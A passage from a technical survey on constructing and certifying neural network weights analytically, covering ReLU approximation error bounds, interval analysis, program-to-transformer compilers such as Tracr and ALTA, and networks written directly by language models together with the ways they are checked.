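For x = 0.3 and m = 3, the three sawtooth values are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, so f_3 is 0.3 − 0.15 − 0.05 − 0.00625 = 0.09375. The eight-piece formula gives the same number, and the true square is 0.09. The networks differ only in how their size grows. In the version in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), no hidden layer has more than five units, which leads to these totals:

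| Composition steps m | Pieces | Units with one hidden layer | Units with m hidden layers | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | at most 15 | 0.0039 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | at most 25 | 0.00024 |
| 9 | 512 | 512 | at most 45 | 0.00000095 |

Every extra layer divides the error by four, whereas the single-layer network has to double in size to achieve the same.

### From squares to other functions

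A network that squares can also multiply, because xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. Write s for the squaring network, and suppose that x and y lie between −M and M. Dividing by 2M keeps every input to s between 0 and 1, and the product is approximately

2M² [s(|x + y|/2M) − s(|x|/2M) − s(|y|/2M)],

where a pair of ReLUs supplies each absolute value. If s is never too low and at most δ too high, a property that *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions using deep ReLU* (2024) also uses, the bracket is off by at most 2δ and the product by at most 4M²δ. With nine composition steps, that is less than 0.000004 for M = 1, but 0.04 for M = 100. And since s(0) = 0, multiplying by zero gives exactly zero, which the shifted version of the squaring network would not guarantee.

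The 2017 version of Yarotsky's paper misprints the factor in front as M²/8 instead of 2M². For M = 1 and x = y = 1, the bracket is 1 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, so the printed formula gives 1/16 instead of 1. Every other product is also sixteen times too small. The theorem that uses this formula, about how network size grows with the required accuracy, still holds because the correction changes only constants. But a script that copied the printed formula would build a network that multiplies incorrectly.

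A network that can multiply can also build polynomials, which can approximate most functions in engineering formulas. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (2019) follows this approach, starting with squaring and building up to general smooth functions and sine waves. For a smooth function, Yarotsky lays a grid over the domain and takes a Taylor polynomial at each grid point, which has the same value and derivatives as the target there. He multiplies each polynomial by a bump that fades to zero at the neighbouring grid points, then adds the results. The weights therefore come from the target's derivatives, and the error bound comes from a limit on how large those derivatives can be. The designer must know both the derivatives and this limit, and the number of grid points grows steeply with the number of inputs.

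Smooth activation functions allow similar guarantees. In *Efficient Estimation of Neural Weights by Polynomial Approximation*, Ritter (1999) approximates the target by a polynomial, then replaces x with an expression such as (e^(tx) − 1)/t, which is close to x when t is small. The result is a sum of exponentials. The logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a common activation function, is almost exactly e^z when z is very negative, so shifted and rescaled copies of it can replace the exponentials. This method gives the weights without iteration and bounds the worst-case error.

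The weights can be very large, however. For x between −1 and 0, the expression (e^(tx) − 1)/t is within t/2 of x, so keeping the error within 0.0005 requires t = 0.001 and an output weight of 1,000. The network then subtracts 1,000 from a number between 999 and 1,000 to get a result between −1 and 0. Ritter warns that very large weights with alternating signs may make a network numerically unstable, so the error bound may not hold after rounding.

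### How errors pass through composed blocks

Constructions like these join many approximate blocks, so they need a bound on the accumulated error. Suppose the target applies T_1 and then T_2, and that the networks N_1 and N_2 approximate them with worst-case errors ε_1 and ε_2. If T_2 has Lipschitz constant L_2, then

|N_2(N_1(x)) − T_2(T_1(x))| ≤ |N_2(N_1(x)) − T_2(N_1(x))| + |T_2(N_1(x)) − T_2(T_1(x))| ≤ ε_2 + L_2 ε_1.

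The second block adds its own error and multiplies the incoming one by at most L_2. For a longer chain, the error E_k after k blocks satisfies

E_k ≤ ε_k + L_k E_(k−1).

Three squaring blocks in a row compute x⁸. The slope of x² is at most 2 between 0 and 1, so L = 2. If each block has error ε, the error bounds after one, two and three blocks are ε, 3ε and 7ε. The three-block bound is about 0.027 for the eight-piece network and below 0.000007 for the network with nine composition steps. After twenty blocks the multiplier is 2²⁰ − 1, about a million, so even the nine-step network has a bound of almost 1, which is useless for a number already known to lie between 0 and 1.

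Blocks that shrink differences are much easier to chain. If every L is 1/2, the total error stays below 2ε no matter how many blocks there are. A designer choosing between ways to break up a formula should therefore compare the Lipschitz constants of the parts as well as their errors.

The inequality also assumes that N_1(x) lies in the domain where N_2's error bound holds. The squaring networks satisfy this because they interpolate linearly between values in [0, 1], so their outputs stay in that range. The version shifted down by 1/512 does not, because it maps 0 to −1/512, which is outside the domain of the next block's error bound.

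A recurrent network applies the same block to its own output again and again, so its errors can build up in the same way. Trischler and D'Eleuterio (2015), in *Synthesis of recurrent neural networks for dynamical system simulation*, study networks that they describe as a special case of the NEF. Let E_max be the worst-case error with which the network's feedforward part approximates the right-hand side of the differential equation, and L the Lipschitz constant of that right-hand side. If the network's time constant is large enough, its state stays within

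2 E_max (e^(LT) − 1)/L

of the true solution up to time T. For L = 1 and E_max = 0.001, this is 0.0034 at T = 1 and 44 at T = 10.

The networks of Trischler and D'Eleuterio did much better in practice than this bound guarantees, because the bound has to allow for every error pushing in the worst direction. More importantly here, the bound requires the maximum error, not the average. Neither least squares nor the gradient descent that Trischler and D'Eleuterio used to fit the feedforward part provides that maximum, so the guarantee depends on a separate proof of E_max.

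### Networks built to be easy to check

A customer who receives the weights without their derivation can check them with interval analysis, one of the methods that need the least computation. It starts with a range for each input and computes a range for every unit in turn. The sum of a number in [a, b] and a number in [c, d] lies in [a + c, b + d], multiplying by a negative weight swaps the two ends, and a ReLU acts on each end separately. The true output always lies in the final range, but that range can be much too wide because the method doesn't track how the units depend on one another. For x − x with x in [0, 1], it gives [−1, 1] instead of 0.

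The width of the range that interval analysis returns depends on the weights as well as on the function. The eight-piece network and Yarotsky's network with three steps compute the same function on [0, 1], and its values there fill exactly the range [0, 1]. The eight-piece network has only positive weights, so interval analysis returns [0, 1]. In Yarotsky's network, the teeth subtract units from one another, so interval analysis gives the first tooth the range [−2, 2], the second [−6, 6] and the third [−22, 22]. Combining them as in the formula for f_3 gives about [−1.22, 2.22]. The derivation proves that the deep network's output stays within [0, 1], but interval analysis cannot establish this from the network's weights.

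Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that for any continuous function f on a bounded, closed domain and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network that interval analysis can bound accurately. For every box of inputs in the domain, interval analysis of the network returns a range that matches the true range of f on that box to within δ at both ends. Since a single point is a box of zero width, the network is also within δ of f at every input.

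Their proof builds the network in four steps:

1. Cut the range of f's values into horizontal slices of height δ/2.
2. Lay a grid over the inputs, so fine that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points.
3. For each slice, add up bumps that equal 1 on boxes where f lies above the slice and drop to 0 before the next grid points, then cap the sum at 1.
4. Multiply each capped sum by δ/2, add them all, and add the minimum of f.

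The cap keeps the ranges tight. Each slice's contribution stays between 0 and δ/2, however much precision interval analysis loses inside the slice, and Baader and colleagues show that at most four slices can contribute to the loss for any one box. They illustrate this with 3x − x³ between −2 and 2, using five slices and a tolerance of 1.6. On the inputs from −1 to 1, the true range is [−2, 2], and interval analysis of their network returns [−2, 1.2]. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) later established a counterpart for networks that run in floating-point arithmetic.

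The tolerance is essential. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers points on a line, spaced 2 apart, with alternating labels. Even for three points, no ReLU network of any shape lets interval analysis confirm each label all the way to the midpoint between neighbours. If the confirmed zones may stop short of the midpoints, the construction of Baader and colleagues works, but it needs depth. Mirman and colleagues prove that no network with a single hidden layer lets interval analysis confirm the labels of nine points over zones that reach 0.5 to each side.

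Building such networks also takes a lot of computation. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to most activation functions in use, but its construction, like the original, is exponential in the size of the domain. Wang and colleagues then showed that no construction can be fast for every target unless P = NP. If a fast method could turn any network with outputs between 0 and 1 into an equivalent one that interval analysis handles to within some δ below 1/2, a single pass over the whole domain would show roughly how large the original network's output can get. That pass would solve 3-SAT, because Wang and colleagues encode a 3-SAT formula as a network whose output can exceed 1/2 + δ if the formula is satisfiable and never exceeds 1/2 − δ if it is not.

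The problem is NP-hard for any tolerance δ below 1/2. At δ = 1/2 it is trivial, because the answer "exactly 1/2" is always close enough. Starting with a network that already behaves well doesn't help, since the hard part is finding weights that let a check that takes little compute confirm the good behaviour. However, the result concerns methods that must work for every target, so it may not apply to a designer with one particular formula. For example, the eight-piece squaring network's positive weights give exact ranges without any special construction.

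## Compiling programs into weights

Some target functions are easier to state as a program than as a formula. Sorting a list, for example, takes a few lines of code but has no useful Taylor polynomial. A compiled network gets its weights from a fixed translator that takes a program as input, so one proof about the translator would cover every network it produces. Most recent translators produce transformers, whose attention heads can carry values from one position in a list to another.

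### RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP) so that each of its operations has a counterpart in a transformer. Every value in a RASP program is a sequence as long as the input. The language supplies two of these sequences, "tokens" (the input itself) and "indices" (0, 1, 2 and so on), and the programmer builds the rest from three main operations. In the table, a feed-forward layer is an ordinary transformer layer, as opposed to an attention layer.

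| Operation | Effect | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Elementwise map | Computes a new value at each position from the values already there | Feed-forward layer |
| Select | Compares a key at each position with a query at each position and returns a table of trues and falses | Scores of an attention head |
| Aggregate | Averages, at each position, the values that the table selects | Weighted average that the head returns |

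For instance, if each position selects itself and every position before it, aggregating the list 10, 20, 30 gives 10, 15, 20. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers.

Weiss and colleagues' compiler calculated how many layers and heads a program needs, but it did not produce weights. Instead, they trained transformers of that size to imitate the program. To argue that feed-forward layers can carry out the elementwise maps, they cited a universal approximation theorem, which proves that suitable weights exist but does not provide them.

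### Tracr

Two years later, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that does supply the weights. They wanted networks with a known mechanism, on which researchers could test tools that try to explain how trained networks work. Tracr proceeds in six steps:

1. Turn the program into a graph with one node for each operation.
2. List the values that each node can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are.
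3. Translate each node separately into an attention head or a feed-forward block, using a library of hand-designed ones.
4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that each comes after the blocks whose results it needs.
5. Give each variable its own directions in the residual stream.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The fifth step makes the separate translations in the third step safe. A categorical variable, which takes one of a few listed values, gets one direction for each value. The stream contains 1 in the direction of the current value and 0 in the others (a one-hot encoding). A numerical variable gets a single direction that contains the number. No two variables share a direction, so a layer can add its result to the stream without changing the other variables.

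### From a program to its matrices

The main example in *Tracr* computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input xyx, the answer is 1, 1/2, 2/3. If the vocabulary is just x and y and inputs have at most three tokens, the residual stream needs nine directions. Three are for x, y and a start marker that Tracr puts before every input, and three are for the indices 0, 1 and 2. One always contains 1, and the other two are for is_x and frac_prevs.

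The first line of the program becomes a feed-forward block that needs only one ReLU unit. This unit reads the direction for the token x with weight 1 and writes to the is_x direction with weight 1.

The second line becomes a matrix of scores, with a row for each query index and a column for each key:

| | Key 0 | Key 1 | Key 2 | Start marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Query 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
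| Query 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The first three columns are the truth table of "key index ≤ query index". The marker's column receives the attention when a program selects nothing at some position, because the head's attention weights must add up to one. Tracr multiplies all these scores by 100 before applying softmax. The third line of the program becomes a matrix with a single non-zero entry, a 1 that carries is_x to frac_prevs.

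At the last token of xyx, each of the three tokens scores 100 and the marker scores 50. Each token therefore gets a weight of 1/(3 + e⁻⁵⁰), and the output is 2/(3 + e⁻⁵⁰), which is about 4 × 10⁻²³ less than 2/3.

Softmax never returns a weight of zero, so the compiled network is not exact in real arithmetic. If a position selects at least one of n tokens and the averaged values lie between 0 and 1, the marker and the unselected tokens together get at most e⁻⁵⁰ + n e⁻¹⁰⁰ of the weight, and the average is off by at most that amount. For a million tokens, this bound is about 2 × 10⁻²².

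A later block can remove the softmax error completely if it only has to tell a few listed values apart. For example, to count selected tokens, Tracr uses a head that returns 1/(1 + w) when w tokens are selected, followed by a feed-forward block that converts this number to w. The head's outputs for 99 and 100 tokens differ by about 0.0001, far more than the softmax error.

Arguments like these could form a proof that Tracr is correct for every program, but Lindner and colleagues concentrate on constructions and examples. Their treatment of combined conditions shows why a full proof would be useful. RASP lets a programmer join two selections with "and" or "or", and a natural way to translate either is to add the two score matrices. This works for "and", because a token scores 2 if it meets both conditions and at most 1 otherwise. A marker score of 3/2 covers the case where no token meets both.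 But for "or", tokens that meet one condition score 1 and tokens that meet both score 2, although they should count equally. After the scores are multiplied by 100, almost all the weight goes to the tokens that score 2. Lindner and colleagues prove that no other score matrix solves this in general, and Tracr accepts neither combination. A reader on the forum LessWrong noticed a mistake in the "and" construction in an earlier draft of their paper.

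### Loops

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) added loops by reusing the same layer weights until a stopping condition holds. One of its programs finds the parity of a string of bits, which is whether the string contains an odd number of ones. Each position starts with its own bit as its parity, and only the first is marked "done". In each round, every unfinished position whose left neighbour is done combines the neighbour's parity with its own and becomes done. For the input 1, 0, 1, two rounds give 1, 1, 0, and the final 0 is the parity of the whole string.

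ALTA stores such steps as transition rules. One rule sets a position's parity to 1 if the position is not done and has parity 0, and its left neighbour is done and has parity 1. A hidden unit tests all four conditions at once, in the same way as unit k in the five-unit controller.

These rules keep the networks small. A lookup table needs an entry for every combination of values, whereas ALTA needs a unit only for each rule. A table for recognising 1,000 ten-letter words would need an entry for each of the 26¹⁰ (about 1.4 × 10¹⁴) possible strings, but 1,000 rules are enough. Shaw and colleagues compiled a program that translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Its variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but the feed-forward layers need fewer than 2,000 hidden units. However, the network needs up to 512 layers to process the longest commands.

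ALTA also has an interpreter that runs a program symbolically, without weights. According to Shaw and colleagues, the compiled network matches the interpreter on every input, within the limits of numerical approximation. They base this claim on the compiler's design and on tests. A compiled addition program correctly added every sampled pair of numbers with 1 to 50 digits, but the sample was a negligible share of the roughly 10¹⁰⁰ possible pairs.

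### Networks that run any program

With Tracr, each new program requires a new network. In 2023, Giannou and colleagues described a looped transformer whose weights implement an interpreter, so the program is part of the input. It runs a variant of SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one memory cell from another and jumps to a given line if the result is not positive. With unlimited memory, this instruction is enough for any computation. Lindner and colleagues call the work purely theoretical, but *Loom* later applied the same idea to C programs. Loom's eight layers have analytically computed weights and repeatedly update a table of 155 by 1,024 numbers that contains the program and its data.

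Bunel and colleagues introduced an earlier design for recurrent networks, Adaptive Neural Compilation, in 2016. *Augmenting Language Models with Composable Differentiable Libraries* (2024) describes how it works. The network has a memory, registers and an instruction counter, and it represents each number from 0 to n − 1 as a one-hot vector. Each instruction has a table of results. With n = 5, the multiplication table has a 1 at position (2, 4, 3), because 2 × 4 = 8, which is 3 modulo 5. Multiplying the table by the one-hot vectors for 2 and 4 gives the one-hot vector for 3. The compiler solves for the weights analytically, and gradient training can then adapt the program.

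As long as every vector is exactly one-hot, this machine runs its program without error, since it only multiplies and adds zeros and ones. But the vectors come from softmax, which in exact arithmetic always leaves a little weight on the wrong values. If a millionth of the weight leaked at each step and nothing restored it, only about 37% would still be on the correct values after a million steps. To prove that a looped machine works, we therefore need a step in the machine that corrects the values and a bound showing that their errors are always small enough for that step to correct. *Loom* includes such a correction inside its layers, because its attention heads return values that drift from the intended +1 and −1.

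### Percepta's interpreter

In January 2026, the survey *The New Compiler Stack* listed program size and the variety of operations as significant limits of this approach. Two months later, in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, Tzamos (2026) announced a transformer from the company Percepta that runs WebAssembly, a low-level language into which ordinary compilers can translate C. The transformer has seven layers and 18 attention heads. It receives the program as tokens and writes out each execution step as more tokens, for millions of steps.

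A transformer cannot change tokens it has already produced, so to read memory it has to find the earlier token that stored a value at the right address. Each attention head has two-dimensional keys and queries for this purpose. A value at address j gets the key (2j, −j²), and a lookup of address i uses the query (i, 1). The score is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²,

which is largest when j = i. The announcement prints the key as (2j, j²), without the minus sign. The score would then be (i + j)² − i², and a lookup of address 3 among addresses 0 to 5 would return the value at address 5.

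Even with the right sign, a neighbouring address scores only 1 less than the correct one. An ordinary softmax over these scores would give the correct address about 56% of the weight, so Percepta's heads take the highest-scoring key instead. The number format must also be precise enough to preserve a difference of 1 between scores that grow with the square of the address. Two values stored at the same address get the same score, so the construction needs another term that favours the later one.

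Tzamos writes that if a compiled Sudoku solver is correct, the transformer's execution of it is also correct, and calls this guarantee universal. Verification by construction aims for this kind of guarantee, but the announcement supports it with demonstrations rather than a proof. The transformer solved every puzzle in the Sudoku benchmarks, including a famously hard one that took just under three minutes. It is also unclear whether the weights were constructed or trained, and if they were trained, the guarantee has no derivation to support it. Tzamos mentions both an interpreter that the model "learns" and machinery that generates the weights, and the comparison table in *Loom* lists them as "constructed or trained, unspecified".

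There is independent evidence that the design can work with derived weights. The austegard.com blog post *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* reports that an AI system rebuilt a small version from the announcement alone, using the key with the minus sign. This version has 12 instructions and 964 parameters, and its output matched a reference interpreter's token for token on every test program. This evidence also comes from tests, which used short programs for tasks such as computing Fibonacci numbers and multiplying by repeated addition.

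An interpreter simplifies the proof in one respect, because it is a single finished network. One certificate would cover every program run on it, without a theorem about the compiler that produced the weights. But the certificate would have to hold for all programs and all their inputs, and users would still rely on the compiler that turns C into WebAssembly. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes other compilers, which write a processor into an existing language model.

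### Compilers with a correctness theorem

Sheneman (2026), in *The Neural Compiler*, states a correctness theorem for a compiler that turns physics formulas into modules for PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. The compiler first flattens a formula into single operations. For the pendulum term −(g/L) sin θ, these are

t₁ = g/L, t₂ = 0 − t₁, t₃ = sin θ, t₄ = t₂ × t₃.

The module then runs the operations in order. According to the theorem, it returns the program's value for every input in a "safe domain", which excludes division by zero, square roots of negative numbers and logarithms of non-positive numbers. Sheneman sketches a proof by induction. Each operation is correct if its inputs are, and those inputs come from earlier operations.

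The theorem is easier to prove than one about weights because the module contains no derived neuron weights; to compute sin θ, it calls PyTorch's own sine function. The theorem also defines the program's value by PyTorch's rounded arithmetic. In float32, e¹⁰⁰ is too large to represent and becomes infinity, but the module still counts as correct because the source program gives infinity too. The theorem rules out translation mistakes but does not bound the difference between the module's output and the formula's value in real numbers. In Sheneman's experiments on 15 physics equations, the compiled and hand-written PyTorch versions had identical errors, which is consistent with the theorem.

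In *Compiling to linear neurons*, Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025) prove a correctness theorem about actual weights. They say compilers of this kind had no such theorem before. Their language, Cajal, has Booleans, conditionals and functions, and its compiler turns functions into matrices.

Cajal represents true by (1, 0) and false by (0, 1) so that linear maps can express functions on them. If true were 2 and false were 5, a function that always returns true would need a weight W with 2W = 2 and 5W = 2, which is impossible. The compiler works out a function's result for each of the two vectors and uses the results as the columns of a matrix. The matrix for "not" therefore has the columns (0, 1) and (1, 0). Programs must also use each variable exactly once, because copying a value and combining the copies is not a linear operation in general.

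The theorem covers every program that returns true or false. A program's compiled vector equals the vector for a value if the program evaluates to that value, and differs from it otherwise. The second condition is necessary because a compiler that represented true and false by the same vector would satisfy the first but be useless. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues give a full written proof, but it covers only linear maps on true and false, without activation functions. The theorem does not apply if trained neurons pass the compiled part an input such as (1.3, 4.7).

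### Machine-checked proofs and checks of single outputs

There seems to be no machine-checked compiler from programs to transformer weights yet, although some of the components exist. TorchLean (George et al.) defines network operations in the proof assistant Lean, and a theorem that a compiler is correct could refer to those definitions. But TorchLean does not verify the external tools that produce networks, which would include a compiler like Tracr.

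Such proofs are also taking less work to write. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how an AI coding assistant proved one step of an ordinary compiler correct in about 96 hours, with a human guiding it but writing none of the proof. The proof has about 7,800 lines, and a closely related one had taken human experts several months. Sheneman's compiler performs the same kind of step, called flattening, and Sheneman's proof sketch covers its correctness in one sentence. The port of CompCert by Wang and colleagues took six weeks. RASP has far fewer operations than C, so a machine-checked version of Tracr looks feasible, although its proof would have to deal with softmax and rounding.

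Without such a theorem, each compiled network needs its own check. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026) presents two alternatives to full verification, testing and credible compilation. In credible compilation, the compiler supplies a proof with each output.

Tracr fixes the vocabulary and maximum input length of every network it compiles, so each network has a finite number of possible inputs, but testing all of them is practical only for the smallest networks.

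Checking the network block by block would take much less computation. For the program that computes the fraction of x's, a checker would compare the nine scores between indices with the condition "key index ≤ query index", confirm that the feed-forward block recognises x, and check that no two variables share a direction. It would then apply the bound on the softmax error. The work depends on the size of these tables, not on the number of possible inputs. Leroy's result about unproved translators applies here too, so proving this checker correct would be as good as proving the compiler correct.

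### Different mechanisms for the same function

A complete proof about a network's outputs does not show how the network computes them. Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, wrote two RASP programs that detect the letter "a" followed immediately by "b", and compiled both with Tracr. One program fetches the previous token and checks the pair directly. The other separately computes whether the previous token is "a" and whether the current one is "b", then combines the results. Lžičař ran both networks on all 30 strings of one to four letters made from "a" and "b". Their outputs matched at all 98 positions, which proves that the networks compute the same function on these strings.

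They store different intermediate results internally. Lžičař disabled the directions that hold these results, which changed about 17% of the outputs. He then tested how well various pairs of directions could account for the changes on strings held out from the fit. The pair that the compiler had assigned to the result accounted for the changes almost perfectly, while other named pairs left a relative error of at least 0.67. But at the final output step, 500 random pairs all did as well as the compiler's own. The method also starts from the compiler's records, so it does not show how to discover the mechanism of an unknown network.

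The difference matters once someone edits the weights. Lžičař compares two ways to add numbers modulo p. A lookup table stores a separate answer for each pair of numbers, so an edit can change one answer without affecting the rest. With a shared rule, any edit affects many answers together. For p = 5, the table allows 100 independent small changes to the network's predictions, while the shared rule allows only four. Proving that both networks add correctly would not show how either responds to an edit.

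Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, found similar differences on a larger scale. They used RASP to build transformers for six algorithms that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva then made 100 variants of each network. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, but their internal vectors showed which algorithm they used. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average against one another and 0.01 against the counting algorithms. Because networks with 96% accuracy can give different answers on some lists, this is weaker evidence than Lžičař's exact agreement.

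A derivation can therefore establish more than a certificate about outputs can. Tracr's derivation also shows which variable each direction contains after each layer, but this holds only for the weights as compiled. Lindner and colleagues used gradient training to compress a compiled sorting network into a smaller residual stream. The smaller network still sorted almost perfectly, but its internal values no longer matched the original's. It had apparently begun to represent each token's target position as a single number instead of a one-hot vector. The compiler's labels for its directions were no longer correct, and tests of its outputs would hardly have revealed the change.

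## Networks written by language models, and how they are certified

A compiler such as Tracr needs its target function as a program in a formal language, but a language model can work out a network's weights from an ordinary description in English. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) named this practice in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. Networks written this way are not verified by construction, so any guarantee has to come from checking the finished weights, which takes only seconds for some networks.

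### The Breakout network

The best-known example is a network that plays Breakout, a game in which a paddle keeps a ball in play while the ball knocks out bricks. Takehi and colleagues used the version in MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games played on a 10-by-10 grid. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra the game's rules and source code, the shape of a network whose 20,486 weights were all zero, and the meaning of the network's inputs and outputs. The model had to return every weight in a single reply, without running code or playing the game.

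The resulting network averaged 517 points over 1,000 games. A network of the same shape that Takehi and colleagues trained for 500 million steps scored 25, but their training was probably poorly tuned. On two other MinAtar games, the trained networks beat the written ones.

The model had different tools in different experiments, which Honnibal (2026) lists in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*. For the MinAtar games, the model had no Python and never ran the network. For the board game Go, it built a much larger network, with 1.5 million weights, in a Python session, and in some versions of that experiment it could also run the network up to 50 times. This difference matters for verification because anyone can read and rerun a script that fills a matrix, whereas a list of 20,486 typed numbers comes with no derivation beyond the model's own notes.

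In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) considers the game scores well measured and praises Takehi and colleagues for releasing complete logs. In his view, the scores show that the model can design a program, which computes where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, and then turn that program into weights. He does not accept them as evidence that the model understands weights that come from training. He also objects that Takehi and colleagues wrote only one network for each game and never compared it with ordinary code that uses the same strategy.

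### The replication at the Alan Turing Institute

Both gaps soon narrowed. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a three-day project, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked the same model for three Breakout networks, which scored 514, 550 and 307. The original result could therefore be repeated, but the same request can also produce a network that scores about 40% less.

Goworek and colleagues also tested whether the model was recalling a network from its training data. They invented two versions of Breakout, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. The network for the standard game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on these. New networks written for the altered games averaged 515 on both, so the model must have worked from the rules it received.

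When Goworek and colleagues asked for the strategy as a Python program, every model's programs outscored its networks. Astra's networks scored between half and two-thirds as much as its programs. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31. Even Astra's networks did poorly on handwritten digits, where there is no obvious program to translate.

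The weights support Maier's description. Only 815 of the 20,486 are non-zero, and the first layer uses just 6 of its 32 units. Two of these units track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column, and nothing in the network responds to the bricks.

To confirm this reading, Goworek and colleagues had two language models independently translate the network back into Python. Both models could analyse the weights but were told not to run the network. Each resulting program chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 tested game states, and the programs and the network had the same average score, 502.9, across 1,000 games.

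This is strong evidence about how the network works, but it comes from only a sample of states. Even a proof that the program and network always agree would not show that the program plays well. The same two language models also translated Breakout networks that scored 14 and 1, and those programs matched their networks in every tested state too, including the mistakes. Certifying a written network requires comparing it with a specification that does not come from the network.

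### Mistakes by the writer

This comparison is necessary because language models make many errors when they write weights. Gross had two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write the weights of small networks as numbers in their replies. Of 95 answers, 40 had the wrong shape. In 38 of those, a matrix that should have had 32 rows had 30, 31, 33 or 34, apparently because the model miscounted the rows.

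A program can immediately reject a matrix of the wrong size, but weights of the right shape that compute the wrong function are harder to notice. Gross therefore also asks the language model to list 5 to 20 situations and the action the network should take in each, and his software runs the network on them. Fifteen answers failed this self-check. When retries did not help, the software sometimes accepted a faulty network, including one that chose the intended action in only 7 of 15 situations.

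The self-check compares the network with what its writer intended, so it cannot detect a mistake in the intention itself. For example, the calendar network with the wrong constant would have passed, because its weights encoded the language model's intended formula.

### Certificates for fifteen networks

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied networks that a language model built by writing a short Python program, which avoids errors in counting rows. They proved 12 of the 15 networks exact. Another computes tax to within $1.90 of the 2024 schedule for every income up to $2 million. The last two decode noisy signals and detect motion. Neither task has an exact answer, so the researchers compared these networks with the best possible statistical rule.

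Their certificates use several methods, because few of the domains are small enough for a checker to run the network on every input:

| Network | Domain | Method | What the checker examines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 327,680 inputs | Enumeration | Every input | 4.5 s |
| Address routing | 2³² addresses | Enumeration | 2²⁰ patterns of 20 bits | 23 s |
| Card-number checksum | 10¹⁶ numbers | Dynamic programming | 145 final states | 0.1 s |
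| Sudoku validity | 9⁸¹ filled grids | Template | 177,878 weights | under 1 s |
| Chess check | Boards with one white king and the kings apart | SMT proof | One proof for each king square | 63 s |
| Gene finder | DNA of any length | Search of reachable states | 192 transitions | under 1 s |
| Shortest paths | Graphs of any size | Local induction | 17 million pairs of numbers | 2 s |

All of them reason in exact whole numbers or fractions, and a separate argument about rounding carries the results over to float32.

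**Enumeration.** Running the arithmetic network on all 327,680 inputs proves it correct. The routing network has more than four billion inputs, but its weights on 12 of the 32 address bits are zero, and no route in the specification depends on those bits. Testing the roughly one million patterns of the other 20 bits therefore covers every address. Both facts are necessary, because a network that ignored a bit that some route depended on would misroute some addresses. Enumeration also exposed the wrong constant in the calendar network and proved the corrected version right for every date in its domain.

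**Dynamic programming.** Card numbers contain a check against typing errors, the Luhn rule. It doubles every other digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and requires the total to be a multiple of 10. Each of the 16 digits contributes between 0 and 9, so the total S is a whole number from 0 to 144. The network's hidden units all put the same weights on the digits and differ only in their biases, so they respond to S and to nothing else about the card number. To recognise a particular total c, a network can use the combination

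relu(S − c + 1) − 2 relu(S − c) + relu(S − c − 1),

which is 1 if S = c and 0 at every other whole number. Adding such bumps at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 140 gives 1 for valid card numbers and 0 for the rest.

The check does not depend on this plan. The checker goes through the digits in order and keeps a list of distinct states, each consisting of the hidden units' sums so far and the correct remainder. If two partial card numbers lead to the same state, the same remaining digits will give the same result for both, so the checker has to follow only one of them. There are 10 states after one digit, 19 after two and 145 after all sixteen. The network's answer matches the correct one in all 145 states, which proves it right for all 10¹⁶ numbers.

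The Sudoku network tests whether a filled grid obeys the rules. It has 243 hidden units, one for each combination of a digit with a row, column or box. Each unit has a weight of −1 on its digit in each of the nine cells and a bias of 1, so it returns 1 if the digit is missing and 0 if it is present. The checker compares every weight with this template, without running the network on any grid. A short counting argument proves the template correct: if nine cells contain all nine digits, each digit appears exactly once.

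**SMT proof.** The chess network reports whether a king is in check, and its hidden units do not reduce to a single total. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore used z3, an SMT solver, a general tool that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. For each square where the white king can stand, they used it to search for a board on which the network's answer is wrong, and it proved that there is none. This counterexample search can take exponential time on an arbitrary ReLU network, but here it took about a minute.

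The gene finder reads DNA three letters at a time and passes its internal state from one step to the next. Starting from the initial state, the checker tried all 64 possible triplets, then did the same from every new state that appeared. It found only three reachable states. The checker confirmed all 3 × 64 transitions and the output for each, which certified the network for DNA of any length.

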